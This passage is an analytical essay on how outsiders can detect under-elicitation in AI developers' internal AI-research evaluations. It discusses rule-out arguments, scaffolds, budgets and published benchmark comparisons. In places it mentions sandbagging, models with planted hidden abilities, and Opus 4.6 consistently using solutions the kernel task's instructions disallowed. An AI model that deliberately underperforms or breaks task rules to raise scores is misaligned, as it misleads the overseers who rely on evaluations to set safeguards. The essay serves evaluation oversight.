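# How outsiders can detect under-elicitation in AI developers' internal AI research evaluations

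## What these evaluations claim and how a weak setup undermines the claim

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to do AI research. An AI research evaluation tests whether a model can do the work of building AI systems, such as speeding up training code or running machine-learning experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fears that a model able to do a large share of this work alone could speed up AI progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk stop working. It explains this concern in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.

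Developers use low scores on these tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and so does not need the safeguards that ability would require. The argument holds only if the tests gave the model a fair chance to perform at its best. Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance on a test. Under-elicitation means testing a model with a setup clearly weaker than one the developer could reasonably have used, so that the score understates the model's ability. This is hard for outsiders to detect because a weak model and a badly tested strong one can get the same score.

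### Anthropic's two suites

The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, is a good example because Anthropic describes its tests there in some detail and wrote the card just as the tests were ceasing to be useful. The relevant threshold is AI R&D-4 in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published scheme for tying safeguards to abilities. A model crosses it if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

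In the first suite, the model has to improve machine-learning code or solve a related engineering problem. Experts wrote reference solutions for most of the tasks, and Anthropic estimated how many hours of human work a given score represents. An eight-hour threshold is therefore a score that a skilled person would need about eight hours to reach, not a time limit on the model.

| Task | What the model must do | Threshold | Estimated human effort | Opus 4.6 |
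|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed up the low-level code that does a program's heavy arithmetic | 100× speedup | 4× is about 1 hour, 200× about 8, 300× about 40 | 190× at best with the standard scaffold |
| Time series | Forecast at least as accurately as an expert's program | Error of 5.8 (medium) or 5.3 (hard), or lower | 8 hours (medium) | 5.76 (medium), 5.86 (hard) |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | Build software that lifts a weaker model's performance | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 at best |
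| Language-model training | Speed up training code for a small model on ordinary processors | 4×, the expert's result | 4–8 hours | 34× |
| Quadruped | Train a four-legged walker in a control task | 12 | 4 hours | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, in two variants |
| Compiler | Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language from its specification | 90% of test cases | 40 hours (complex tests) | 98.2% (basic), 65.83% (complex) |

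The second suite is closer to researchers' daily work. Anthropic built it from training materials for alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) and from scaled-down versions of projects its own staff had done. The overall score is a weighted average of the task scores, with more weight on better tasks and on those that cover crucial skills. Anthropic intended a score below 0.6 to rule out AI R&D-4, while a higher score proved nothing by itself but called for a closer look. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124.

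### The rule-out argument

A test used in this way is a rule-out evaluation, in which a score below a set threshold counts as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Safety researchers call the broader form of reasoning an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that developers had until then relied mainly on such arguments. For Anthropic's second suite, the argument is roughly as follows.

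1. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would be able to do most of the tasks in the suite, and would score at least 0.6.
2. Evaluators tried to get the model to do the tasks.
3. The model scored below 0.6.
4. The evaluators came close to the best score that any reasonable setup would have produced.
5. So the model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, and the safeguards for that threshold are not yet due.

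Step 4 often goes unstated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, call it "adequate capability elicitation" and separate it from the assumption in step 1, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones. They want regulators to make developers state and defend both assumptions. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes the elicitation assumption in its template for inability arguments. One premise in the template is that the model fails the tasks even after further training on them, and another is that such training reliably brings out what the model can do. Even if a developer proves the first premise, the argument fails without the second.

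According to Barnett and Thiergart, how good the elicitation has to be depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse, evaluators need to get as much out of the model as the likely attackers would. Evaluating the danger of a model acting on its own requires getting close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have done this.

AI research fits neither case neatly. The people best placed to extract research from a new model are the developer's own engineers, who have its best internal tools and strong reasons to use them. A sensible standard is therefore what those engineers could get out of the model in the months after the test. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, supports a similar standard. Developers who sign it promise that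 their evaluations will match the tools and software with which people will actually use the model.

### The score as a function of the setup

It helps to write the score with its settings attached:

S(model, scaffold, budget, attempts)

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides how it works through a task. The budget covers how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, how long it may run, and how much computing power it may use for its own experiments. An attempt is one independent run from the start. The number of attempts has to be reported with the rule for combining them, because the average of 30 runs and the best of 30 runs are different numbers. Anthropic ran every evaluation 30 times and in most cases reported the best. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers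 elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration.

The elicitation gap is the difference between two values of S for the same model on the same tasks:

gap = S(model, stronger setup) − S(model, reported setup)

An elicitation gap is always relative to a specific stronger setup. For example, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory bug) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The gap was therefore 66 percentage points relative to Naptime with one attempt and 95 relative to Naptime with several.

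Written this way, step 4 of the argument becomes something an outsider can aim at. If the threshold is T, the rule-out survives only while

gap < T − S(model, reported setup)

for every stronger setup the developer could reasonably have used. Had a model scored 0.50 on Anthropic's second suite, a gap of 0.10 would have been enough to sink the conclusion. At 0.20, the same gap would have changed nothing. A critic does not need to show that the testing was perfect or imperfect in general, only that a realistic improvement could use up the margin. There may be some hidden slack as well, since Anthropic describes 0.6 as a conservative line, but nobody outside can tell how much.

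### What a second score can prove

If somebody gives the same model a better scaffold and it scores higher on the same tasks, the first score understated the model's ability, since nobody retrained it in between. An equal score does not show that either setup was adequate. Both setups may have been good, but they may also have cut the model off at the same point, or neither team may have found the way of working that suits it.

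This asymmetry limits what an outsider can conclude. Each value of S is a lower bound on what the model could score with the best possible setup, and no number of lower bounds establishes an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. OpenAI partly concedes this in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes as describing any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of the exercise is to put an upper bound on capabilities.

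These evaluations are meant to put a ceiling on what a model can do, but a score alone can't establish one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance, and spends most of its length on what a developer would have to argue before anyone should believe that a given procedure does so. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems more accurate than calling such a bound impossible. If several well-funded teams with different ideas all fail to move a score, a large gap between that score and the model's true ability becomes less likely, and a developer whose model scores well below the threshold can reasonably rely on that. This is still a judgement about probabilities, and it becomes less reliable as the margin shrinks.

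A higher score in a rerun (a later test of the same model by someone else or with a different setup) does not always prove that the original setup was too weak. The model may have gained the points by breaking the rules. In two subtasks of a kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly disallowed, and points gained that way would not be evidence of skill at writing kernels. A small rise may also be luck. And if the stronger setup includes further training on similar tasks, the testers may have taught the model a new ability rather than uncovered one it already had.

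### When the test is saturated

Under-elicitation matters less once a model passes the threshold anyway. A better scaffold could only have raised Opus 4.6's score further above the 0.6 threshold, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604. Anthropic judged most of its automated tests saturated, meaning scores were too high for the tests to rule anything out, and said it would probably drop them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would work for early models but stop working as models became more capable.

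Other evidence then has to support the claim. For Opus 4.6, that evidence was mainly a survey of sixteen staff. By September 2026, it was research speed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model remained far from substituting for the company's researchers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI.

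Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cast doubt on that claim. Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to its internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

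*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements Anthropic then made about the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. A day later, the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

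Elicitation affects these newer claims less directly. Measurements of how fast staff work reflect the scaffolds they actually use, so there is no separate test setup that could be weak. But METR's estimate relies on a trend in benchmark scores, so it depends on testers taking equal care with every model. If they took less care with the newest models than with older ones, progress would look slower than it was. And if a developer offers a new, harder suite as a rule-out, the whole argument applies again, including step 4.

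### Other reasons for a low score

There are other possible explanations for a low score besides under-elicitation. The one that gets the most attention is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. The EU code lists the two separately, asking signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. They call for different remedies. A better scaffold helps a model that lacked tools or memory, but it may not help with a model that is deliberately failing. Researchers have run separate experiments on models with a planted hidden ability to see which methods work in that case.

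A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline a test task that it could have done. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) rightly distinguishes arguments that a model is incapable, which require testing it as it was before safety measures, from arguments about control, which a reliable refusal can support. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 without the refusal training and used the highest score that any version achieved. Refusals are visible in the transcripts, so anyone with access to them can find them. Software bugs also lower scores, and the EU code calls for developers to give testers enough engineering support to catch both problems.

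An evaluation's tasks can also undermine its claim. If they are easier than real research, a model can pass them without being able to do the job. Opus 4.6 crossed most of the first suite's thresholds while still failing many real research tasks at Anthropic that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Easy tasks cause false alarms, which err on the side of caution. Tasks unlike real research are a worse problem, because a model might do badly on them and still do the dangerous work by some other route. In that case a low score doesn't rule out the danger, however good the scaffold was, so an outsider who reruns the suite with an excellent setup and gets the same score learns very little about the danger.

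### Why a developer might test weakly, or well

Good elicitation takes time and computing power. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, with enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Those weeks fall just when a company wants to release its model. Anthropic reports that its staff, "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure that was testing Opus 4.6, and that they left out three of the forty challenges in a public cybersecurity benchmark for reasons of infrastructure and timing. A setup that is weak because the team ran out of time yields the same S as one that someone weakened on purpose, and outsiders can usually detect the gap long before they can tell whether it was deliberate.

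Crossing a threshold also brings new requirements. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic's policy requires a written case that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how the company has reduced them. At the next threshold, AI R&D-5, it requires at least a level of security meant to stop hostile states from stealing the model. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold therefore has a reason not to try another scaffold. Anthropic weakened this incentive for Opus 4.6 by preparing the risk report anyway, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement of the model's abilities.

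Developers have a commercial incentive to elicit strong performance on public tests, because high scores sell models. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software bugs, Anthropic averaged 25 trials of Opus 4.6 at its maximum effort setting and got 80.84%. It then reported that an added prompt, which among other things told the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times", raised the score by about half a percentage point, to 81.4%. Customers don't see a leaderboard for the internal research suites, so that incentive is missing there, and it is useful to compare how much effort a developer's system card reports for each kind of test. The Opus 4.6 card does fairly well on this comparison, since Anthropic volunteered that an experimental scaffold had reached a 427-fold kernel speedup, more than double the standard scaffold's best, which a company trying to hide capability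 would be unlikely to publish.

### Three kinds of outsider

The reader has only what the developer publishes. For Opus 4.6, that means the tasks, thresholds and scores above, the number of trials, and a general account of the elicitation, covering tools, prompts refined after failures, self-reflection and external memory. In its account of the two suites, Anthropic does not give a token budget (the cap on text per attempt) or explain what the experimental scaffold did differently. Readers can look for inconsistencies and missing settings, but they can measure a gap between two scores only if the developer has published both.

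An outsider who reruns an evaluation normally has the same paid access to the model as any customer and can choose the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, but usually lacks the test. Anthropic's suites are internal, so an independent rerun has to use other tasks, and measuring the gap as defined above requires the same ones. Outsiders also can't use the versions without refusal training or the unreleased models, and lacking the unreleased models can matter a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, and that the internal models make this argument untenable. Government institutes get somewhat more access. The American and British institutes tested Opus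 4.6 before release and were due to receive a minimally redacted copy of Anthropic's capabilities report, but Anthropic lists the subjects of their tests as weapons, cyber capabilities, safeguards and misalignment, not AI research.

A reviewer working under a confidentiality agreement can learn far more about a developer's testing than other outsiders, but may be unable to show the public the evidence for its conclusions. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, which no one could have done by reading published results or rerunning tests. In return, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown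 Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

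## How the scaffold changes the score

Among the settings in S(model, scaffold, budget, attempts), the scaffold is the hardest to quantify. Token budgets are measured in tokens, but scaffolds have no such unit, so the only way to learn how much a scaffold affects the score is to run the same model with a different one.

### What each part is for

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a very simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds add parts to this loop, each of which handles a way models fail without it.

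Tools let the model act, and usually include a command line and a way to run Python, often with a file editor and a web browser. Small details of how these tools work matter a great deal. When METR tried a ready-made version of ReAct in 2024, it performed very poorly until METR swapped in its own command tools, which shortened long outputs and stopped commands that ran too long. A training script can print thousands of lines or hang for hours, and either can ruin a run even if the model understood the problem.

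Context management helps an agent remember its earlier experiments so that it doesn't repeat them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and a day of experiments produces far more. Some scaffolds summarise the older part of the conversation, and others keep notes. The MARS agent, described in *MARS* (2026), writes short lessons by comparing each new program with the best one so far and working out which change made the difference. It keeps the 30 most recent lessons. About 66% of its solutions used at least one lesson, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed this memory. MARS also splits its programs into several files, so that a program can be longer than the model can write at once. On the easier competitions in its test set, its best programs averaged about 1,100 lines with this feature and 475 without it.

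Context limits can also be accidental. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had limited models able to read a million tokens (word fragments) to 200,000 during its AI research tests. Anthropic then reran Opus 4.6, and the scores it lists barely differ from the earlier ones. The bug therefore seems to have done little harm, but nobody could have known that before the rerun.

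Search keeps an agent from spending the whole run polishing its first idea. *FML-bench* (2026) describes how several research agents search. The AI Scientist v1 generated a batch of ideas and carried out each one separately, without applying lessons from one to another. Its successor explores a tree of possible programs and keeps a journal that carries lessons between branches. AIDE alternates between improving its best working program and repairing broken ones. AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that favours branches with good scores so far while still trying neglected ones. MARS uses the same method but penalises slow programs; 19.5% of the programs it tried beat its previous best with the penalty, compared with 16.1% without it. Running a simple agent many times and keeping the best result is a cruder form of search.

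Search is only useful if the agent can check its own work well enough to tell which candidate is best. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the run. A scaffold that saves every scored version and submits the best one would prevent that loss. Noisy measurements can also mislead the agent. Anthropic reports that during one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky timing as a new best. *AIRA2* (2026), from a team at Meta, found that this kind of noise explains why earlier research agents got worse on long runs. Other researchers had blamed overfitting, in which an agent tunes its program too closely to the data it checks against.

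Sub-agents are additional copies of the model, each with its own instructions and context. They keep side tasks from filling up the main agent's context, and they can stop it from acting on the first idea it generates. METR uses a scaffold called Triframe, in which one sub-agent gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is closer to a simple loop, but its main agent can start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. These extra calls use tokens, so a scaffold with many sub-agents may need a larger token budget before it outperforms a simple loop.

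### Opus 4.6 on the kernel task

Developers rarely publish two scores for the same model on the same task with different scaffolds. Anthropic did so for Opus 4.6, reporting kernel results of 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. Relative to the experimental scaffold, the standard scaffold's elicitation gap is 237× (427× minus 190×).

The difference is larger when measured in human effort. A 200× speedup represents about 8 hours of skilled work and a 300× speedup about 40, so the same model falls just short of a day's work with one scaffold and goes well past a week's work with the other. In this range, a program 1.5 times as fast represents five times as much labour. A scaffold that reduces the model's speedup by a third could therefore hide most of the human effort that its result would otherwise represent.

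The difference between scaffolds did not affect the verdict, because the model's mean score was already above the 100× threshold and the task could not rule anything out with either scaffold. But if the threshold had been at the 40-hour mark, the standard scaffold's best result would have fallen below it and the experimental scaffold's above it. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", and it described its case for ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold as more tenuous than for any previous model.

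The later card for Mythos Preview lets readers compare the gain from a better scaffold with the gain from a better model. Anthropic reports a best speedup of 399.42× for Mythos Preview using the standard scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Compared with Opus 4.6, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252.42× | 1.3 times |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | 2.2 times |
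| Mythos Preview | Standard | 399.42× | 2.1 times |

On this task, changing the scaffold improved the score slightly more than moving to the stronger model did. Someone who had seen only the standard score for Opus 4.6 would have underestimated the model by roughly the gap between that score and Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's table gives no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

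These are best results, though, which are noisy. Opus 4.5's best speedup is a third higher than Opus 4.6's, even though Opus 4.5 is the older and generally weaker model. Anthropic also left the 427× run out of its chart of individual results, so readers can't tell whether the experimental scaffold helped in most runs or produced a single very good one. The run proves that Opus 4.6 could reach 427×, but it is weaker evidence of how much the scaffold usually adds.

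### Research benchmarks with the model held fixed

Public benchmarks provide larger samples. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had one graphics processor and up to 12 hours, and the researchers ran every model three times on each paper. A separate model graded the work against detailed lists of requirements that the researchers wrote with the papers' original authors.

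Most of the models stopped long before their time was up, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The researchers built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop early and prompted the model to work in small steps. The average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% for OpenAI's o1 and from 2.6% to 8.5% for the smaller o3-mini, but fell from 21.0% to 16.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was the only model that had not often stopped early, so it had the least to gain from losing that option. The researchers also suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

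All of these models are now very old, and their scores aren't evidence of current ability, but they still show that the choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. Claude beat o1 by almost 8 points with the original scaffold and lost by more than 8 with the new one. A developer that tests all its models with one scaffold appears to treat them equally, but may be testing some much more weakly than others.

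The best controlled comparison for newer models uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent wins a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human entries. *MARS* compared three scaffolds on two of Google's Gemini models, with the same hardware, a 24-hour limit and three runs of each combination. The table shows the percentage of competitions in which the agent won a medal.

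| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1 | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 | 37.8 | 13.4 |
| MARS | 43.1 | 56.0 | 12.9 |
| Gain from AIDE to MARS | 20.0 | 23.6 | |

The older model with the best scaffold won more medals than the newer model with either of the other two scaffolds. Switching from AIDE to MARS added about twice as many medals as upgrading the model and keeping AIDE. The relative gain from switching was also larger on harder competitions. The newer model won 1.4 times as many medals with MARS as with AIDE in the easiest group, and about twice as many in the two harder groups.

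MARS's developers also ran the other two scaffolds and had good reason to put more care into their own, so the true differences may be smaller. Still, results from other teams suggest there is real room for improvement. *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists published medal rates for the same Gemini 3 model of 50.7% with a scaffold called Kapso and 64.4% with Famou-Agent 2.0. Each team used its own settings, so the difference between those two figures can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, but both are far above AIDE's 32.4%.

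Better scaffolds often come with extra hardware. *AIRA2* reports an average percentile rank of 81.5% on a 30-task version of MLE-bench, against 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent. One of the changes was a scheduler that runs experiments on several processors at once, so part of the gain may come from computing power. The researchers removed the new parts one at a time and found that each was necessary. An enlarged version of MARS, with more processors and two searches running side by side, raised the medal rate from 56.0% to 62.7%.

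### A memory change on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the scaffold made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark outside AI research. An agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra's scores, in per cent, varied with how much reasoning ARC Prize asked for:

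| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings (how hard the model is told to think), so the 37.2-point difference between them isn't purely the effect of the scaffold. At equal effort, the difference ranges from about 36 to about 80 points. Astra's score seems to depend heavily on the effort setting with the Standard harness, while with the Provider Adapter the setting hardly matters. A plausible explanation is that the Standard harness forced the model to keep working out things about the game that it had already understood.

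The better scaffold was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so a tester could not have defended the weaker setup as a way to save money. ARC Prize publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. A common minimal scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies. A rule-out evaluation is meant to establish what a particular model can do, and the Standard score would have been badly misleading for that purpose.

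### Evidence that scaffolds add little

METR's own attempts to improve its agents produced much weaker results. In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 groups, ranging from programming puzzles to general knowledge questions. With METR's basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR attributed this gain (26 points before rounding) to OpenAI's post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and teaches it, among other things, to follow instructions.

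METR then improved the scaffold around that same version. It adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it is hard to make the model dramatically more capable through later elicitation.

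Both figures are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, so the 26-point figure may be too high. It also chose tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between its agents, which may have inflated both gains. But the gains could instead be too low, because METR had limited access to the model and left several obvious techniques untried. Only one of the 195 tasks was a machine-learning experiment, and it carried 1% of the weight. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so even in this experiment a poor scaffold could easily lower the score, although a good one was hard to improve.

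METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds did worse than the products that AI companies had, by 2026, spent years refining, and found no evidence that they did. It compared them on time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It ran Claude Code against ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's coding product Codex against Triframe on GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times to allow for chance and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Codex did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

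METR also read transcripts to see what had gone wrong. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. Both products mostly serve people who check on the work as it progresses, whereas the agent works alone on METR's tasks.

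METR considered whether it had tested the commercial products unfairly. It gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. METR also corrected some runs that the scoring software had wrongly failed because of stray spaces or line breaks. It admitted that its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and that prompts encouraging the agents not to give up early might help moderately. The GPT-5-Codex model might also benefit more from Codex than plain GPT-5 does, but METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

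In reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR accepted that its measure has large confidence intervals and too few long tasks. This makes a moderate benefit from a scaffold easy to miss. A doubling across the board would be harder to miss, and METR found no sign of one.

### Whether the gains are shrinking

Scaffolds may now add less to scores because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from what succeeds. When those tasks involve many steps and real tools, the model learns to plan its work, check it and recover from errors, which scaffolds used to supply. The large effect of post-training in METR's first experiment fits this explanation, as does the failure of Claude Code and Codex to beat simpler loops. If it is right, a plain scaffold is usually enough for the kinds of task the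 model practised in training. Research with vague goals and no automatic score would be the exception, because companies find it harder to train models on such work.

A general coding product can now do well on research benchmarks too. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) reports that Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 won medals in 73.3% of the MLE-bench competitions, far more than any of the older combinations in the MARS comparison. The paper's own specialised research agent won medals in 80.0%, only 6.7 points more, but it won 49 gold medals to Claude Code's 34, and its model costs were about a twelfth as high. This compares two complete systems, and the people who built one of them ran the test, so it is weak evidence about the value of the scaffold alone.

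The MARS comparison is a more direct test, and the gain in points did not shrink. Moving from AIDE to MARS added 20.0 points on the older Gemini model and 23.6 on the newer one. The ratio of the MARS score to the AIDE score fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in how easily an agent can score its own work. An agent can test a Kaggle program on data it has set aside, and it can time a kernel, so a scaffold that searches can try many candidates and keep the best. METR noted in 2024 that it could not use some published search methods because they assume feedback after each submission, which its tasks did not provide. AI research evaluations often resemble the Kaggle and kernel tasks, with a clear score that the agent can measure for itself. METR's results are therefore good evidence that a competent simple loop is hard to beat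 on general software work, but much weaker evidence about a suite in which the model has to make code faster or a prediction more accurate.

Training may also tie a model more closely to certain scaffolds. Astra's results suggest that a model can come to depend on keeping its own reasoning between requests. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If this continues, scores will depend less on clever additions to the scaffold and more on whether the scaffold suits the model. METR's comparison is some evidence against this, since neither model did better in its own company's product.

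Developers also use their staff's opinions as evidence of how much a better scaffold could add. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked sixteen employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reports that each of them had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it recorded the result as none out of sixteen. It mentions no similar conversation with the other eleven. Following up with only those five could only lower the count, so it is a poor way to settle the question, even if all five changed their minds for good reasons.

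For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed eighteen people and did not follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures, such as false statements about how a system worked that a single test would have corrected. It argued that better elicitation would not generally fix such problems, since several employees had been working on them full time for months. That argument is serious, and stronger than the survey, but it concerns judgement and reliability in open-ended work. It is little evidence of how much faster the model's kernels could run with a better search.

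### Signs of a weak scaffold

Records of individual runs can show some signs of a weak scaffold. An agent that stops with most of its time left, as most models did in PaperBench, may only need a scaffold that makes it keep working. Frequent tool errors, repeated experiments and good solutions that the agent later breaks suggest that part of the scaffold is missing or faulty. Outsiders need transcripts to see most of this, but a developer could, without revealing secrets, publish how many runs ended early or produced nothing usable.

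A high rate of invalid entries is a good reason to suspect the scaffold, but a low rate shows only that the agent usually managed to submit a valid entry. *MARS* reports that with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, AIDE failed to produce a valid entry in about 17% of runs, compared with about 1% for the MARS scaffold. AIRA-dojo failed in only about 2% of runs, yet the share of competitions in which it won a medal was 18 percentage points lower than the MARS scaffold's.

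When a newer model scores worse than its predecessor, the scaffold may suit the older model better. The Mythos Preview card lists better results for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.6 on three of six tasks (kernels, time series and the compiler). The earlier card for Opus 4.6 had described "marked improvements across all tasks" in the first suite, which includes all three. The reversals could also be due to luck, since Anthropic usually reports the best of many runs, or to a change in how it tested Opus 4.5. An outsider can't tell which from the tables, but can reasonably ask Anthropic to explain the difference.

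Readers can also compare the test scaffold with what the same developer offers elsewhere. If customers get a longer context, better memory or more useful tools than the model had in the safety test, the developer should be able to explain why. A higher score from the developer's own experimental scaffold is stronger evidence, because it shows that someone at the company had found a better setup. On tasks where the agent can measure its own progress, readers should check whether the scaffold searched for better solutions, because the largest published gains come from search on such tasks.

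Comparisons between models are suspect when the scaffold changes along with the model. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. In a safety report, the same mistake could make an older model look safely weak only because the developer tested it with a worse scaffold.

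## How token budgets, time limits and experiment compute cap the score

A scaffold that searches for better solutions needs enough budget to search. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) compares a new research scaffold with several existing ones on four tasks from the FrontierSWE benchmark. The new scaffold did worse than the strongest existing one on all four tasks with a quarter of the token budget, but better on all four with the full budget. A developer that compared the two on the smaller budget would have chosen the scaffold that does worse on the full budget.

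*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some published evaluations state their limits in tokens, some in turns and some in hours. Four limits matter for a research agent, and raising one does little if a different one is constraining the agent.

### Four separate limits

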